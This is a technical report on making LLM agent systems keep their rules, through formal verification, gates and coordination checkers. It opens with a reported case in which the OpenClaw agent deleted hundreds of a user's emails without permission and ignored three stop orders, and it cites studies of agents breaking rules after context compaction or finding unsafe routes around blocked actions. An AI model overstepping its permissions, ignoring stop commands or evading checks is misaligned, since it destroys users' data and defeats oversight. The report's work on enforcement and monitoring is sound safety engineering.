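The best-known example is from February 2026. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and a screenshot in which she tells it to stop three times in three minutes. It kept going, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw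 AI Agent* (2026) puts the number of deleted emails in the hundreds, though that summary is AI-generated.

Yue wrote that the size of her real inbox triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. Ahmed (2026), *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that the same approach had worked on a small test inbox and that she called trusting it with the real one a "rookie mistake". Her explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the screenshot shows the deletions but not the compaction summary. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later post saying she had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but might have missed something. Compaction also doesn't explain why her orders to stop had no effect; those may have been missed signals.

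Experiments show that compaction can cause this kind of failure. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a similar inbox task and instruction. The agent never deleted emails without permission before compaction, but it did in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails without permission in two of those, compared with 28 of the other 75. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with such deletions from 30 to 13. Some may have remained because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into an instruction to delete promotional emails and spam.

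In a larger set of tests, the summarising methods kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Stating an instruction late in the conversation or repeating it helped, as did compacting shorter histories. The most effective remedy was to have a small model read each user message and copy any lasting instruction to a separate list, which the scaffold then added to the summary. This preserved more than 90% of the instructions.

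In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine tasks with rules such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. No model broke a rule while the full text was in its context, but after compaction, models broke rules in 30% of runs. A separate language model judged whether each summary had kept the rule. The violation rate was 38% when the rule was missing from the summary and 0% when it was kept. Chen kept the summaries short, as guidance for production systems recommends, but short summaries lose more rules. Raising the length limit from 15 words to 300 lowered the violation rate from 28% to 7%.

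Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, but by only six for rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. The release system's rule is specific to its organisation, because a model doesn't learn in training that version 8 needs approval from a particular subagent.

Violations also depended on where the scaffold kept the rule. In a test with three models, they rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message but did not rise when it was in the system message, which compaction left unchanged. In the main experiment, adding the rule back after each compaction reduced violations to zero.

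### Rules in code and rules in the prompt

Suppose the planner's instructions tell it to deploy only approved versions, and nothing else enforces this. The scaffold later compacts the planner's history to a few lines, ending with "Next step: deploy version 31". The planner calls the deployment tool, and version 31 goes live without a review. If the tool itself looked up the approval, it would refuse the call even after compaction, because its check doesn't rely on the planner's history.

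Claude Code makes the same distinction. Its permission rules and hooks are part of the program, so compaction doesn't remove them. Some written instructions also survive because Claude Code reloads them from disk. But Anthropic warns that rules tied to particular files enter the message history when the agent opens those files, and are lost when compaction summarises that history.

A separate check can lose a rule in the same way if it gets the rule from the conversation. If a user tells Claude Code not to deploy before a review, the auto-mode classifier treats that instruction as a reason to block deployments. But it rereads the instruction from the conversation at each check, so the rule can be lost if compaction removes the instruction. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

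In Yue's case, the simplest protection would have been to give the agent permission to read emails but not to delete them. The agent could then have suggested deletions, and a separate program could have deleted exactly the emails she approved. This would have worked even if the agent had forgotten every instruction.

Code can't replace every written rule. The deployment tool can confirm that an approval exists, but it can't check whether the review was careful. That depends on the reviewing subagent, which is a language model with a limited context window. If it reviews 30 versions in one session, compaction may remove its instruction to run every test. The scaffold can avoid this by starting each review in a new session and loading the full instructions from disk.

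## What a guarantee can and cannot say

The deployment tool's check is ordinary code, so people can prove what it will do even though nobody can predict what the language models around it will write. The proof allows for any output from the models, so it holds whichever models are used, but it covers only questions that ordinary code can settle.

### A model that may return anything

A transition system consists of a set of states, a starting state, and rules for moving from one state to another. In the release system, a state records the current version, the approvals, the holder of each lock, and the contents of each mailbox. A run is a sequence of states that begins at the starting state and follows the rules. Proving that the system never breaks a requirement means showing that no run breaks it.

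The output of a language model call isn't known in advance, so the proof allows any output the scaffold accepts. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) takes this approach with PocketFlow, a very small agent framework, using an interface that gives the model four kinds of action. The paper proves that PocketFlow reads files only inside a chosen folder, calls only tools on an approved list and stays within a step limit. A proof checker took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the program.

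The proof holds whatever the model writes, because every possible output leads to a run that the proof already covers. A more capable model, or one under an attacker's control, can only lead to a different one of those runs. According to *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026), a method that doesn't depend on the model's internals can't do better than this. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) applies the same idea to programming languages. It treats the model as an arbitrary function that writes code, and proves that the guarantees of a language's type system also hold for programs that call the model.

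The proof also has to cover runs that a real model would rarely produce. In one, the reviewing subagent approves version 7 without opening it. The system still follows its one rule, because the rule requires only an approval. The proof is therefore no evidence that any approval was wise.

Code can replace some of the judgement. If the scaffold accepts an approval only when the test server's own log shows that the version passed every test, one can also prove that no version goes live after failing a test. It still takes judgement to decide whether the tests cover the right faults. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that handles email and payments. A program can check exactly whether transfers to one recipient exceed a daily cap, but checking whether an email contains personal information requires a judge that sometimes makes mistakes.

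If a judge can make mistakes, a guarantee can only concern its error rates. Ray shows that for any given information, there is a best possible trade-off between missing violations and blocking harmless actions. An operator can set the judge's threshold to keep the miss rate below, say, 5%, but this assumes that future violations resemble the examples used to set it, and an attacker will try to make them look different. In some cases, the only threshold that meets the target blocks every action.

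Blocking also changes what an agent does next, so error rates measured without blocking may not apply once it starts. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which checks blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, but it shows that a guarantee about individual actions can fall far short of one about whole tasks.

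### Always and eventually

Two operators are enough to state most requirements on a run. "Always P" means that P holds in every state of the run, and "eventually P" means that P holds in at least one state, now or later. The release rule and its natural companion are then:

always (if version v has gone live, the reviewing subagent has approved v)

always (if a component has requested a review of v, eventually the review of v ends)

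The release rule is a safety property, and the requirement that reviews end is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the standard definitions, in which a property is a set of runs:

- In a safety property, every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Once version 8 has gone live unapproved, nothing that happens later can make the run comply.
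- In a liveness property, every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. A review that has lasted ten hours may still end in the next minute.

"Safety" has a technical meaning here. First-come, first-served ordering and freedom from deadlock are safety properties, while freedom from starvation is a liveness property.

Some requirements combine safety and liveness, such as "version 7 stays off the live service until its approval arrives, and the approval does arrive". Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the idea can be explained without it. Given a property P, let S contain every run whose finite beginnings can all be continued into runs in P. S is a safety property, because any run outside it has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into a run in P. Let L contain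 the runs in P together with all runs outside S. The runs in both S and L are then exactly the runs in P.

We still have to show that L is a liveness property. If a finite beginning can be continued into a run in P, that run is in L. If it can't, every continuation is outside S and therefore in L.

Separating safety properties from liveness properties is useful because they need different proofs. A safety proof uses a statement that every step preserves, while a liveness proof uses a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever, such as the number of open objections.

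### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a program that watches a run and can only halt it can enforce only safety properties. The program sees each step just before it happens, so it is what this report calls a gate, known in the literature as an execution monitor.

To enforce a requirement, the program must halt every run that would violate it after a finite number of steps. At that point it has observed only the beginning of the run, so it also halts every other run that begins the same way. This is correct only if no continuation could have satisfied the requirement. A requirement that meets this condition for every violating run is called a safety property. For example, if the program halted a review after ten hours for failing to end, it would also halt reviews that were a minute away from a verdict.

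A system can stay safe by halting, so a proof that it is safe does not show that it will finish its task. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves that each step of its system leads either to a secure state or to a halt, a condition that a system halting at its first step would also meet.

Guarantees about individual runs also cannot cover requirements that compare several runs. Suppose the operator wants the reviewing subagent's verdict not to depend on who wrote the code. Finding a violation requires comparing two runs that differ only in the author, so no single run can show one. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies this limit to the guardrails of language-model agents, which check one run at a time.

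Even some safety properties are unenforceable. Consider two requirements with a limit of 60 seconds:

- The reviewing subagent gives a verdict within 60 seconds of every request.
- Once 60 seconds have passed without a verdict on a version, the deployment tool does not deploy that version.

The verdict deadline and the ban on deployment are both safety properties, since each violation happens at a definite moment. The ban is enforceable because only a deployment can break it, and the tool can refuse to deploy. The deadline is unenforceable because it is broken by time passing, which a gate cannot prevent. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates actions that a program can prevent from those it can only observe. For example, a program can block logins for three time units after a failure, but it cannot ensure that a delivery follows a request within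 three time units. A scaffold can therefore guarantee a time limit that fails closed, but a timely verdict is only a target.

### Will the review end?

We can sometimes prove that a review will end, even though a gate cannot make it end. The proof needs assumptions because the transition system includes runs in which the reviewing subagent waits forever while other components act. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (2018) states that no interesting liveness property holds without assuming at least progress, roughly the assumption that a system doesn't stop while it can still act.

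Fairness assumptions go further and concern each component. Weak fairness means that a component that can act at every moment from some point on will eventually act. Strong fairness means that a component that can act again and again will eventually act, even if it can't act continuously. The starved monitor described earlier could take the repository lock only when it was free, and each time a subagent took it instead. Weak fairness permits this to continue forever because the lock was never continuously free, while strong fairness rules it out.

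A fairness assumption can easily be false. *Justness* (2019) describes such assumptions as unwarranted by default because ordinary implementations tend not to be fair, and *Enabling Preserving Bisimulation Equivalence* (2021) repeats this reason. A scaffold's designer should therefore make the assumption true, for example by granting the lock in order of arrival and limiting how long each component may hold it.

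A fair lock alone doesn't guarantee that the review ends. The model service must also respond to every call, and the model must eventually return a verdict. If the model can return anything, its output could be a request for one more test every time. Assuming strong fairness for the model's choices would rule this out, because a verdict that is always possible would then eventually occur. But there are no good grounds for that assumption, and the livelocks described earlier are evidence against it.

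A guarantee that a review will end does not need assumptions about the model if the scaffold enforces limits. Suppose the scaffold allows at most 50 rounds, cuts off each round, including any tests, after two minutes, and records "no verdict" if the rounds run out. As long as the scaffold keeps running, a review that has started ends within 100 minutes, in an approval, an objection or no verdict. No such limit can guarantee that a good version eventually gets approved, because that depends on the model.

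### A proof of the release rule

A small state machine is enough to prove the release rule. Its state has four parts:

- c is the number of the current version.
- R is the set of versions the reviewing subagent has ever approved.
- A is the gate's record, the list of approvals that the deployment tool consults.
- D is the set of versions that have gone live since the machine started.

At the start, c is 7 and the three sets are empty. Four kinds of step can change the state:

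| Step | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Save | None | c goes up by 1 |
| Approve v | Version v exists | Add v to both R and A |
| Withdraw v | None | Remove v from A |
| Deploy | c is in A | Add c to D |

The components can take these steps in any order and any number of times, so the machine includes runs in which the reviewing subagent approves everything it reviews. The release rule is that every version in D is also in R.

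The usual way to prove such a rule is to find an inductive invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no step can make false. Such a statement holds in every state the machine can reach.

The release rule alone is not inductive. Consider a state in which c is 8, A contains 8, and both R and D are empty. The rule holds there, but a Deploy step would break it by adding 8 to D. The machine can never reach this state, but the rule by itself doesn't exclude it. The invariant therefore needs a second part:

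every version in A is in R, and every version in D is in R.

At the start, all three sets are empty, so both parts hold. Now suppose that they hold in some state, and consider each possible step:

- Save changes only c, so both parts still hold.
- Approve adds v to A and R together, so A is still contained in R. D hasn't changed and R has only grown, so D is still contained in R.
- Withdraw only removes a version from A.
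- Deploy adds c to D only if c is in A. Every version in A is in R, so c is in R as well.

No step can break the invariant, so every version that goes live has an approval. The approval also came before the deployment, because a Deploy step doesn't change R. The proof covers any number of versions and every interleaving of these steps.

Real policies are longer. The one in *Tether* (2026) has 24 rules and many lists of permitted items and exceptions. A language model writes the proofs, also by induction over the steps of a run. Its mistakes do little harm here, because a proof checker rejects faulty proofs.

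### Removing one assumption at a time

The proof assumes that the table lists every step and that each step happens all at once. In a real system, these are assumptions about the scaffold, and if any of the three below fails, a short run can break the rule. Each run starts with c at 7 and the sets empty.

| Assumption removed | Run that breaks the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every deployment passes the gate | The coding subagent copies version 7 to the live server with a shell command. | D contains 7, R is empty |
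| Comparison and deployment are atomic | The reviewing subagent approves 7. The tool finds that c, which is 7, is in A. The coding subagent saves version 8. The tool deploys the current version. | D contains 8, R contains only 7 |
| Only an approval can add to the gate's record | The coding subagent saves version 8 and writes 8 into A. The tool deploys version 8. | D contains 8, R is empty |

Moon and Varshney's guarantee also requires every outside effect to pass through the interface they checked, and they note that the guarantee gets weaker as that interface gets broader. If one of the permitted actions is "run any shell command", the proof establishes little more than that the agent ran a shell command. It is also hard to find every route to an outside effect. Schneider warned that a system may have many ways to send a message, some buried deep inside it, and a rule about sending has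 to cover them all.

Without atomicity, the Deploy case of the proof fails, because c may have changed since the tool compared it with A. The remedy described earlier, in which the tool deploys the exact version it compared, doesn't need atomicity. Its proof adds a third part to the invariant, that the compared version is in R. This stays true through any delay, because R never loses a member.

Moon and Varshney leave concurrency and timing out of their formal model, so their proof cannot rule out a run like the one in the table. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026), Sterling deals with the problem by letting only one component, a simple checking function, change the shared state. The function tests each proposed change against the invariants and then makes or refuses it. Two agents then cannot jointly overspend a shared budget the way the two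 transfers did in Peng's example. Sterling proves that the invariants hold for every possible sequence of model responses.

The scaffold has to keep the gate's record where no other component can write to it. Schneider lists this isolation among the conditions for enforcement. The scaffold must also make sure each approval comes from the reviewing subagent, since a forged message would have the same effect as a forged record.

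### Proving the wrong statement

A correct proof can still be useless if the formal statement doesn't match what the owner wants. Sterling points out that a system will enforce a badly specified invariant exactly as written. Moon and Varshney found a less obvious version of this problem when they had language models write the formal descriptions. In one set-up, the model could see the program's code, but the template it had to fill in didn't fit the program. The model left a field empty, so the rule about that field was true only because there was nothing to violate it. The description still passed all three of the researchers' quality checks.

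The release proof could go wrong in the same way. If the description of the Deploy step omitted the addition of versions to D, D would stay empty. Every version in D would then trivially be in R, and a proof checker would accept the result whatever the real tool did. One precaution is to check that the description allows at least one run in which D is not empty. If it allows none, the description is wrong.

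Translating requirements from ordinary language into formal statements often introduces errors. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A person who knows what the rule is for should therefore read the formal statement, even if a computer has checked the proof.

### Unbounded queues and too many states

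The release machine has no mailboxes, and adding them can make the analysis impossible in general. *On Communicating Finite-State Machines* (Brand and Zafiropulo, 1983) studies components that each have finitely many states and exchange messages through queues. A language-model agent fits this description if its scaffold has finitely many states and the model may return any output from a finite list. When the queues have no size limit, no program can decide for every such system whether it can deadlock.

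No program can always predict whether components with unlimited message queues will deadlock, because an unlimited queue can serve as memory. A component can store a text of any length in a queue, one symbol per message. If a partner sends each message back, the component can go through the text repeatedly and change symbols as they pass. Such a system can carry out any computation, so a program that could always predict its deadlocks could also predict whether any given program will ever halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible.

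People can still analyse particular systems. Brand and Zafiropulo give an example with two components, a user and a server, that have three states each and queues that never hold more than one message. The user sends a request just as the server sends an alarm. Both messages arrive, but the user keeps waiting for the result and the server keeps waiting for the alarm to be acknowledged. An exhaustive search finds this deadlock immediately.

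The question also becomes decidable if every queue has a size limit, or if there are only two components and only one of the queues between them is unlimited. *Bounded Reachability Problems are Decidable in FIFO Machines* (2021) adds cases in which the pattern of messages is restricted. A scaffold can cap its mailboxes, but it then needs a rule for full ones. Making senders wait for space can cause a new deadlock, and dropping messages can lose a warning.

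Decidable questions can still take far too long to answer. *Exposure to Deadlock for Communicating Processes is Hard to Detect* (1983) shows that finding deadlocks with limited queues is PSPACE-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of components. Five components with 20 states each have 3.2 million combined states, and ten have about 10 trillion. A mailbox that holds up to ten messages of four kinds has 1,398,101 possible contents, so five such mailboxes have about 5 × 10^30 combinations. Many of these combinations never occur, but those that do may still be too many to search.

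People therefore usually search small versions of a system. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) warns that this can miss errors that appear only at a larger scale, like the slot deadlock that needs four parent agents. An inductive proof avoids the search, and the one for the release rule needed only four cases. But someone had to find the extra statement about A, and no method can find such a statement for every system.

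### Effects that cannot be undone

Under the formal definition, every violation of a safety property is permanent, but in practice some are easy to repair. If an unapproved version 8 goes live, a rollback can replace it within minutes, and it may have done no harm. But a rollback cannot recall an email, make leaked data secret again or restore deleted records that had no backup. A formal model with an "undo" step that returns the system to an earlier state may therefore be accurate for the repository but wrong for the customers who received the email.

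Irreversible effects also reduce what a gate can enforce. Ray's example is the requirement that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. A more powerful mechanism could hold each payment until its confirmation arrived, then release both. A gate that has to allow or block each payment immediately cannot enforce this requirement, because it cannot take back a payment whose confirmation never comes, and any payment it blocks might have been confirmed.

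Some outside services offer a way around this by splitting an action in two, as when a hotel reserves an amount on a guest's card and charges it later. The scaffold can then cancel the reservation if the confirmation doesn't arrive in time. Most email systems don't offer this option.

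## Verifying coordination before the system runs

The proof of the release rule needed only four cases, but a real agent system has more components and messages, and its developers keep changing the scaffold. Several groups have therefore built tools that automatically check coordination before the system runs.

There are three main approaches to verifying coordination before the system runs. The first is model checking, the method that exposed the Remote Agent's lost wake-up. *TraceFix* uses it to find and repair faults in protocols written by a language model. The second is static analysis, which checks the code that sets up a workflow for known kinds of mistake without running it. Chen and colleagues built a static analyser, APSIS, from their collection of bug reports. The third is correctness by construction, which generates each component's program from one overall plan in a way that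 rules out certain faults. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents ZipperGen, a tool that does this.

| | TraceFix | APSIS | ZipperGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A task in ordinary language | The code of an existing workflow | A chart of all the components' messages and actions |
| What a clean result establishes | No deadlock, and no lock or message left behind, in a model of limited size | No match with any of 12 bug patterns | Every partial run can still be completed, provided every call returns |
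| Left out | Whether agents follow the protocol, and whether the work ever ends | Bugs that fit no pattern | What happens inside each call, including any locks it takes |

### Finding and repairing faults in a protocol

In *TraceFix*, a language model reads the task and lists the agents, the locks they share, the channels they can use to send messages, and the messages each channel may carry. It then writes a program for each agent in PlusCal, a language for describing concurrent algorithms. A standard translator turns these programs into TLA+, which describes a system as states and the steps between them, and the model checker TLC searches those states.

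The PlusCal program represents each agent decision as an open choice, such as "approve or request changes". TLC explores both branches under every interleaving of the other agents' steps.

TLC checks four main requirements:

- Two agents never hold the same lock.
- The system never reaches a deadlock.
- No agent ends while it still holds a lock.
- No message remains unread once all the agents have finished.

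If a requirement fails, TLC prints a counterexample, the sequence of steps that led to the failure. The language model uses it to edit the PlusCal program, and TLC searches again. This continues until TLC finds no violation.

In one benchmark task, TLC found nearly the same deadlock as in the altered release system, between a developer and a test runner that both needed the repository lock and a build server. The repair removed the build server from the developer's program, so neither agent ever needed both resources at once.

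The same protocol had a less familiar fault. The reviewer's program ended after three approvals, but a developer whose code failed a later test needed another review, and the reviewer might have stopped by then. In the repaired version, the reviewer keeps working until every developer has reported being finished.

Agents that leave too early accounted for six of the 29 repair attempts. In the largest example, seven agents were writing a survey paper. The data analyst handled one request from each researcher and then exited. When the reviewer sent a section back, its researcher asked for new figures and waited forever, the reviewer waited for the researcher, and the editor waited for the reviewer. The counterexample had 97 steps. After two repairs, TLC searched 7.7 million states without finding a violation.

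The benchmark has 48 tasks: 16 scenarios, each at three levels of difficulty. Thirty protocols passed on the first attempt, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. Only four of the 16 hardest tasks passed on the first attempt, but all nine tasks with locks and no messages did, because models reliably reproduce the well-known solution of taking locks in a fixed order. The faults came from messages combined with retries, branches and multi-step exchanges.

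A model can also pass the check by simplifying the protocol, so a final pass rate of 100% does not show that every protocol does what its task needs. In five of the 29 repair attempts, TLC had run out of time, and the remedy was to allow fewer waiting messages or to simplify what happens after a failure. *TraceFix* acknowledges that this can remove behaviour the task needs. For example, removing the second review after a failed test makes a protocol easier to verify but much less useful when tests fail.

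The result also holds only for the number of agents in the model and for short message queues. By default, each queue holds at most three messages, since unlimited queues can make the question undecidable. TLC reports any run that would exceed the limit as a violation rather than ignoring it. Of the five hard tasks with the most channels, four passed with limits of three, five and seven, and the fifth did not finish within five minutes at any of these limits.

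### What happened when agents ran the protocols

After verification, *TraceFix* copies each agent's PlusCal program into that agent's prompt. When the agents run, a check rejects any attempt to use a lock, channel or message that is not on the agent's list. The paper calls this check a monitor, but by this report's definitions it is a gate.

The researchers compared four ways of running the agents in 3,456 runs, which covered all 48 tasks, two models and up to two injected faults. The table shows results for the stronger model, GPT-5-mini, with 432 runs per row.

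| Arrangement | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol in the prompt, with the gate | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Protocol in the prompt, without the gate | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator program handles all locks and messages | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| A shared chat room, with no locks or protocol | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediator had the fewest deadlocks but met every objective in fewer than half of its runs, because it could not adapt when a tool failed. With a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points with the gate or the mediator and by 30 to 36 points in the other two arrangements. *TraceFix* presents the smaller drop as a benefit of the verified protocol. But agents without the gate also had prompts derived from that protocol, so the comparison is better evidence for enforcing the protocol than for verifying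 it.

A separate experiment tested verification itself by running two versions of the protocol for each of 15 tasks, one that had failed TLC's check and one that had passed. Both versions ran with the gate. Deadlock or livelock fell from 31.1% of runs (42 of 135) to 14.1% (19 of 135), and average completion rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. The difference was largest when the researchers injected faults, which forced the agents to retry. Verification can only help in this way if the first draft has a flaw, and TLC found none in 30 of the 48 first drafts.

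In the task with the repository and the build server, the faulty version did not deadlock in any of its nine runs, even though TLC had shown that it could. Without injected faults, that version met all its objectives, so a developer who tested it only under those conditions would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

### Why verified protocols still fail

TLC verifies an exact sequence of steps, but the gate doesn't enforce that sequence. Suppose the verified program tells the coding subagent to release the repository lock before requesting the test server, but the subagent requests the server while still holding the lock. The gate allows the request because both resources are on the subagent's list. If the reviewing subagent then requests the lock while holding the server, the two subagents deadlock again.

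*TraceFix* attributes the deadlocks that still occurred with the gate in the main comparison to such departures. It suggests recording each agent's position in its program so that the scaffold can reject any operation that doesn't come next. The mediator's results suggest that these programs would also need branches for tool failures.

The other gap is liveness. TLC did not check whether every run ends, because requiring this would rule out correct protocols in which a reviewer has good reason to keep rejecting a fix. Two subagents in livelock, passing a fix back and forth forever, therefore meet all four requirements, as does a system in which one agent starves while the others keep working. The published figures combine deadlock and livelock, so they don't show how many of the 19 remaining failures were livelocks.

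### Searching workflow code for known mistakes

*TraceFix* writes a new protocol, but most developers already have a workflow. Many frameworks represent it as a graph whose nodes are steps and whose arrows show which step can follow which. Chen and colleagues collected 861 issue reports from 13 open-source frameworks and classed 783 of them as faults in a workflow's logic rather than in, for example, its installation or the quality of the model. They sorted these faults into six categories, which the examples below apply to the release system.

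| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Stalled and runaway workflows | A reviewed fix always goes back to the coding subagent, and the loop has no exit |
| Broken data handoffs | The reviewing subagent returns a paragraph of text, but the deployment tool expects a version number |
| Misrouted dispatch | The planner sends a fix to "reviewer", but the step's name is "review" |
| Corrupted shared state | Two reviewing subagents write to one list of objections at the same time, and one set disappears |
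| Unwired subflows | A nested testing workflow never receives the version it should test |
| Role and interrupt violations | The planner, which should only assign work, also has the deployment tool |

About three quarters of the bugs aren't visible in the graph alone. In the lost objections example, the graph shows two reviewing subagents, each with an arrow to the same list. The graph is the same whether the framework merges simultaneous writes, which preserves both sets of objections, or keeps only the last write, which loses one set.

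APSIS therefore adds labels to the graph that record how each shared item combines simultaneous writes, which inputs a step needs before it can start, and what role each step plays. The labels exposed a bug of the same kind in an example workflow from NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit. Parallel steps summarised parts of a batch and wrote to a shared list that had no rule for merging. The workflow lost a summary or crashed, but only on batches large enough for two steps to write at once.

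Chen and colleagues tested APSIS on 135 faulty workflows and their corrected versions. It found 84% of the faults, and 91% of its warnings were correct. Without the behavioural labels, it found 50% of the faults. That is still more than the quarter of bugs visible in the graph, probably because the remaining patterns also check data types. Three language models found 77% to 88% of the faults in the same workflows, but raised false alarms on 49% to 67% of the corrected versions, compared with 8% for APSIS.

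Precision is likely to be lower than 91% in practice, because half of the test workflows were faulty. If only one workflow in ten had a fault and the error rates stayed the same, 54% of the warnings would be correct. Recall is also likely to be lower, since the benchmark includes only faults that leave a trace in the workflow's code or structure. The results from projects outside the benchmark are more convincing. APSIS found 36 previously unknown bugs in 21 code repositories, and the maintainers have fixed 33 and confirmed the other three.

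A workflow that triggers no warning can still be wrong. For example, APSIS accepts a request for human approval as a valid place for a workflow to end, because a run may pause there. It therefore doesn't treat a branch that ends with such a request as a dead end, even though nothing would receive the person's answer.

### Checking that every route passes an approval

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar analyser for four frameworks. One of its optional checks is close to the release rule. The developer names the sensitive tools, such as the deployment tool. The analyser then deletes every human approval step from the graph and looks for any remaining route from the start to one of those tools, since such a route bypasses approval.

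This check covers every route in the graph, including those no test has taken, but a system can pass it and still break the release rule. A route that approves version 7, then saves and deploys version 8, would pass because it includes an approval. The check would also accept a graph in which the approval step leads to deployment even if the person says no.

The analyser can also check every route against rules about the order of events. The example rule "deploy approval" requires an approval after a deployment and before the next one. A system could therefore deploy an unreviewed version, collect the approval afterwards and still satisfy the rule. Checking every route would not catch this, because the rule puts approval after deployment instead of before it.

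Xavier and colleagues tested the analyser on 18 workflows they had written themselves, some with deliberate faults. They point out that the results show what it can detect but not how common such faults are.

### Generating the components' programs from one chart

APSIS and *Agentproof* look for faults after a developer has written the workflow. ZipperGen prevents some of them by starting from a message sequence chart, a notation that engineers have long used for communication protocols. The chart has a vertical line for each component and arrows between the lines for messages. In ZipperGen, the developer writes the chart as text, using messages, actions, choices and loops. Every choice or loop has an owner, the one component that decides which branch to take or whether to keep looping. Model calls, tool calls and human decisions are all actions, and the theory assumes only that their results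 have the right data type.

Bollig and colleagues give an example with four components. A planner writes a plan and decides whether it needs a review. If it does, a human reviewer writes a critique and sends it to an orchestrator. In either case, the planner sends the plan to an executor, which carries it out and reports the result to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then writes a summary.

In a step called projection, ZipperGen derives a separate program for each component by keeping only the parts of the chart that involve that component. A message becomes a "send" in the sender's program and a "receive" in the receiver's, and does not appear in the others.

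| Component | Program after projection |
|---|---|
| Planner | Write the plan and decide whether it needs a review. Send this decision to the reviewer and the orchestrator. If the answer is yes, send the plan to the reviewer; otherwise record that there was no review. Send the plan to the executor. |
| Reviewer | Wait for the decision. If it is yes, receive the plan, write a critique and send it to the orchestrator. |
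| Executor | Receive the plan, carry it out and send the result to the orchestrator. |
| Orchestrator | Wait for the decision. If it is yes, receive the critique. Receive the result and write the summary. |

The developer's chart doesn't include the messages that carry the planner's decision. ZipperGen adds them because the orchestrator otherwise can't determine whether a critique will arrive. If it waits for one when the planner has skipped the review, it waits forever. If it takes whatever arrives first, it may take the result before the critique and be unable to continue correctly.

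An even simpler example shows that no projection can always avoid such messages. Component A tosses a coin until it comes up tails, and component B has to take one step per toss. The chart contains no messages between them, and only A has access to the results of the tosses, so B can't determine when to stop unless A sends it a message. The overhead is modest, because each decision adds at most one short message to each other component.

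Projection from a global description is an older idea. A session type specifies the order and data types of the messages in a conversation, and multiparty session types derive one local type per participant from a global one. Standard versions require that a participant not notified of a choice can behave consistently whatever the outcome, so they reject some global descriptions. ZipperGen avoids this restriction by notifying every affected component of the choice. Choreographic programming, in which the developer writes the whole distributed system as one program, is closer to ZipperGen. HasChor, a library for this approach, also broadcasts the outcome of each choice.

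Because projection works for every chart with consistent data types, a language model can write the chart while the system is running. In a small test, models had to write charts that divided an arithmetic problem among three calculators. GPT-4.1 wrote an acceptable chart on the first try in all ten cases, and all ten ran to completion, but only six gave the right answer. The other four misapplied a rule about division by zero. These errors did not violate the guarantee, which covers only coordination.

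### Deadlock freedom does not put the review first

The executor may finish before the reviewer, even though the review comes before the execution in the text of the planner's chart. The order in the text only determines the order of events within one component, or of events connected by a chain of messages. The planner sends the plan to the reviewer and can then send it to the executor immediately. The executor's program contains nothing about the reviewer, so the two can work at the same time.

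Bollig and colleagues intend this, and note that the review "influences the final outcome but does not block execution". In the release system, the same arrangement would let the deployment tool put version 7 on the live service while the reviewing subagent was still reading it. Every component would finish and the orchestrator would receive both the critique and the result, so the system would not deadlock, but it would still break its one rule.

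To enforce the rule, the chart needs a chain of messages from the approval to the deployment:

1. The planner sends version 7 to the reviewing subagent, and no longer sends anything to the deployment tool.
2. The reviewing subagent tests version 7 and decides whether to approve it. It owns this choice.
3. If it approves, it sends version 7 to the deployment tool, which deploys it and reports the result to the orchestrator.
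4. If it doesn't approve, it sends its objections to the orchestrator, and the deployment tool does nothing.

After projection, the deployment tool's program waits for the reviewing subagent's decision and deploys only if the decision is "approved". The choice in step 2 is essential because a chart that only placed the deployment after the review would let rejected versions go live too. The message in step 3 must also contain the reviewed files or their fingerprint, because an instruction to deploy the current version could deploy files that changed after the review.

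### Calls that never return

Bollig and colleagues proved that ZipperGen's projected programs have the same complete runs as the chart, apart from the added decision messages. It follows that the programs are free of deadlock, which here means that every partial run can be extended to a complete one. They checked the proofs with Lean, a proof checker.

The theorem covers only runs that end. It assumes that every loop eventually stops, and it does not guarantee that any particular call returns. If the reviewing subagent's model call hangs, the orchestrator waits forever for a critique. This is not a deadlock by the paper's definition, because the run could be completed if the call returned, but the operator would still have a stalled release. The researchers leave to future work calls that never return and the time limits needed to handle them.

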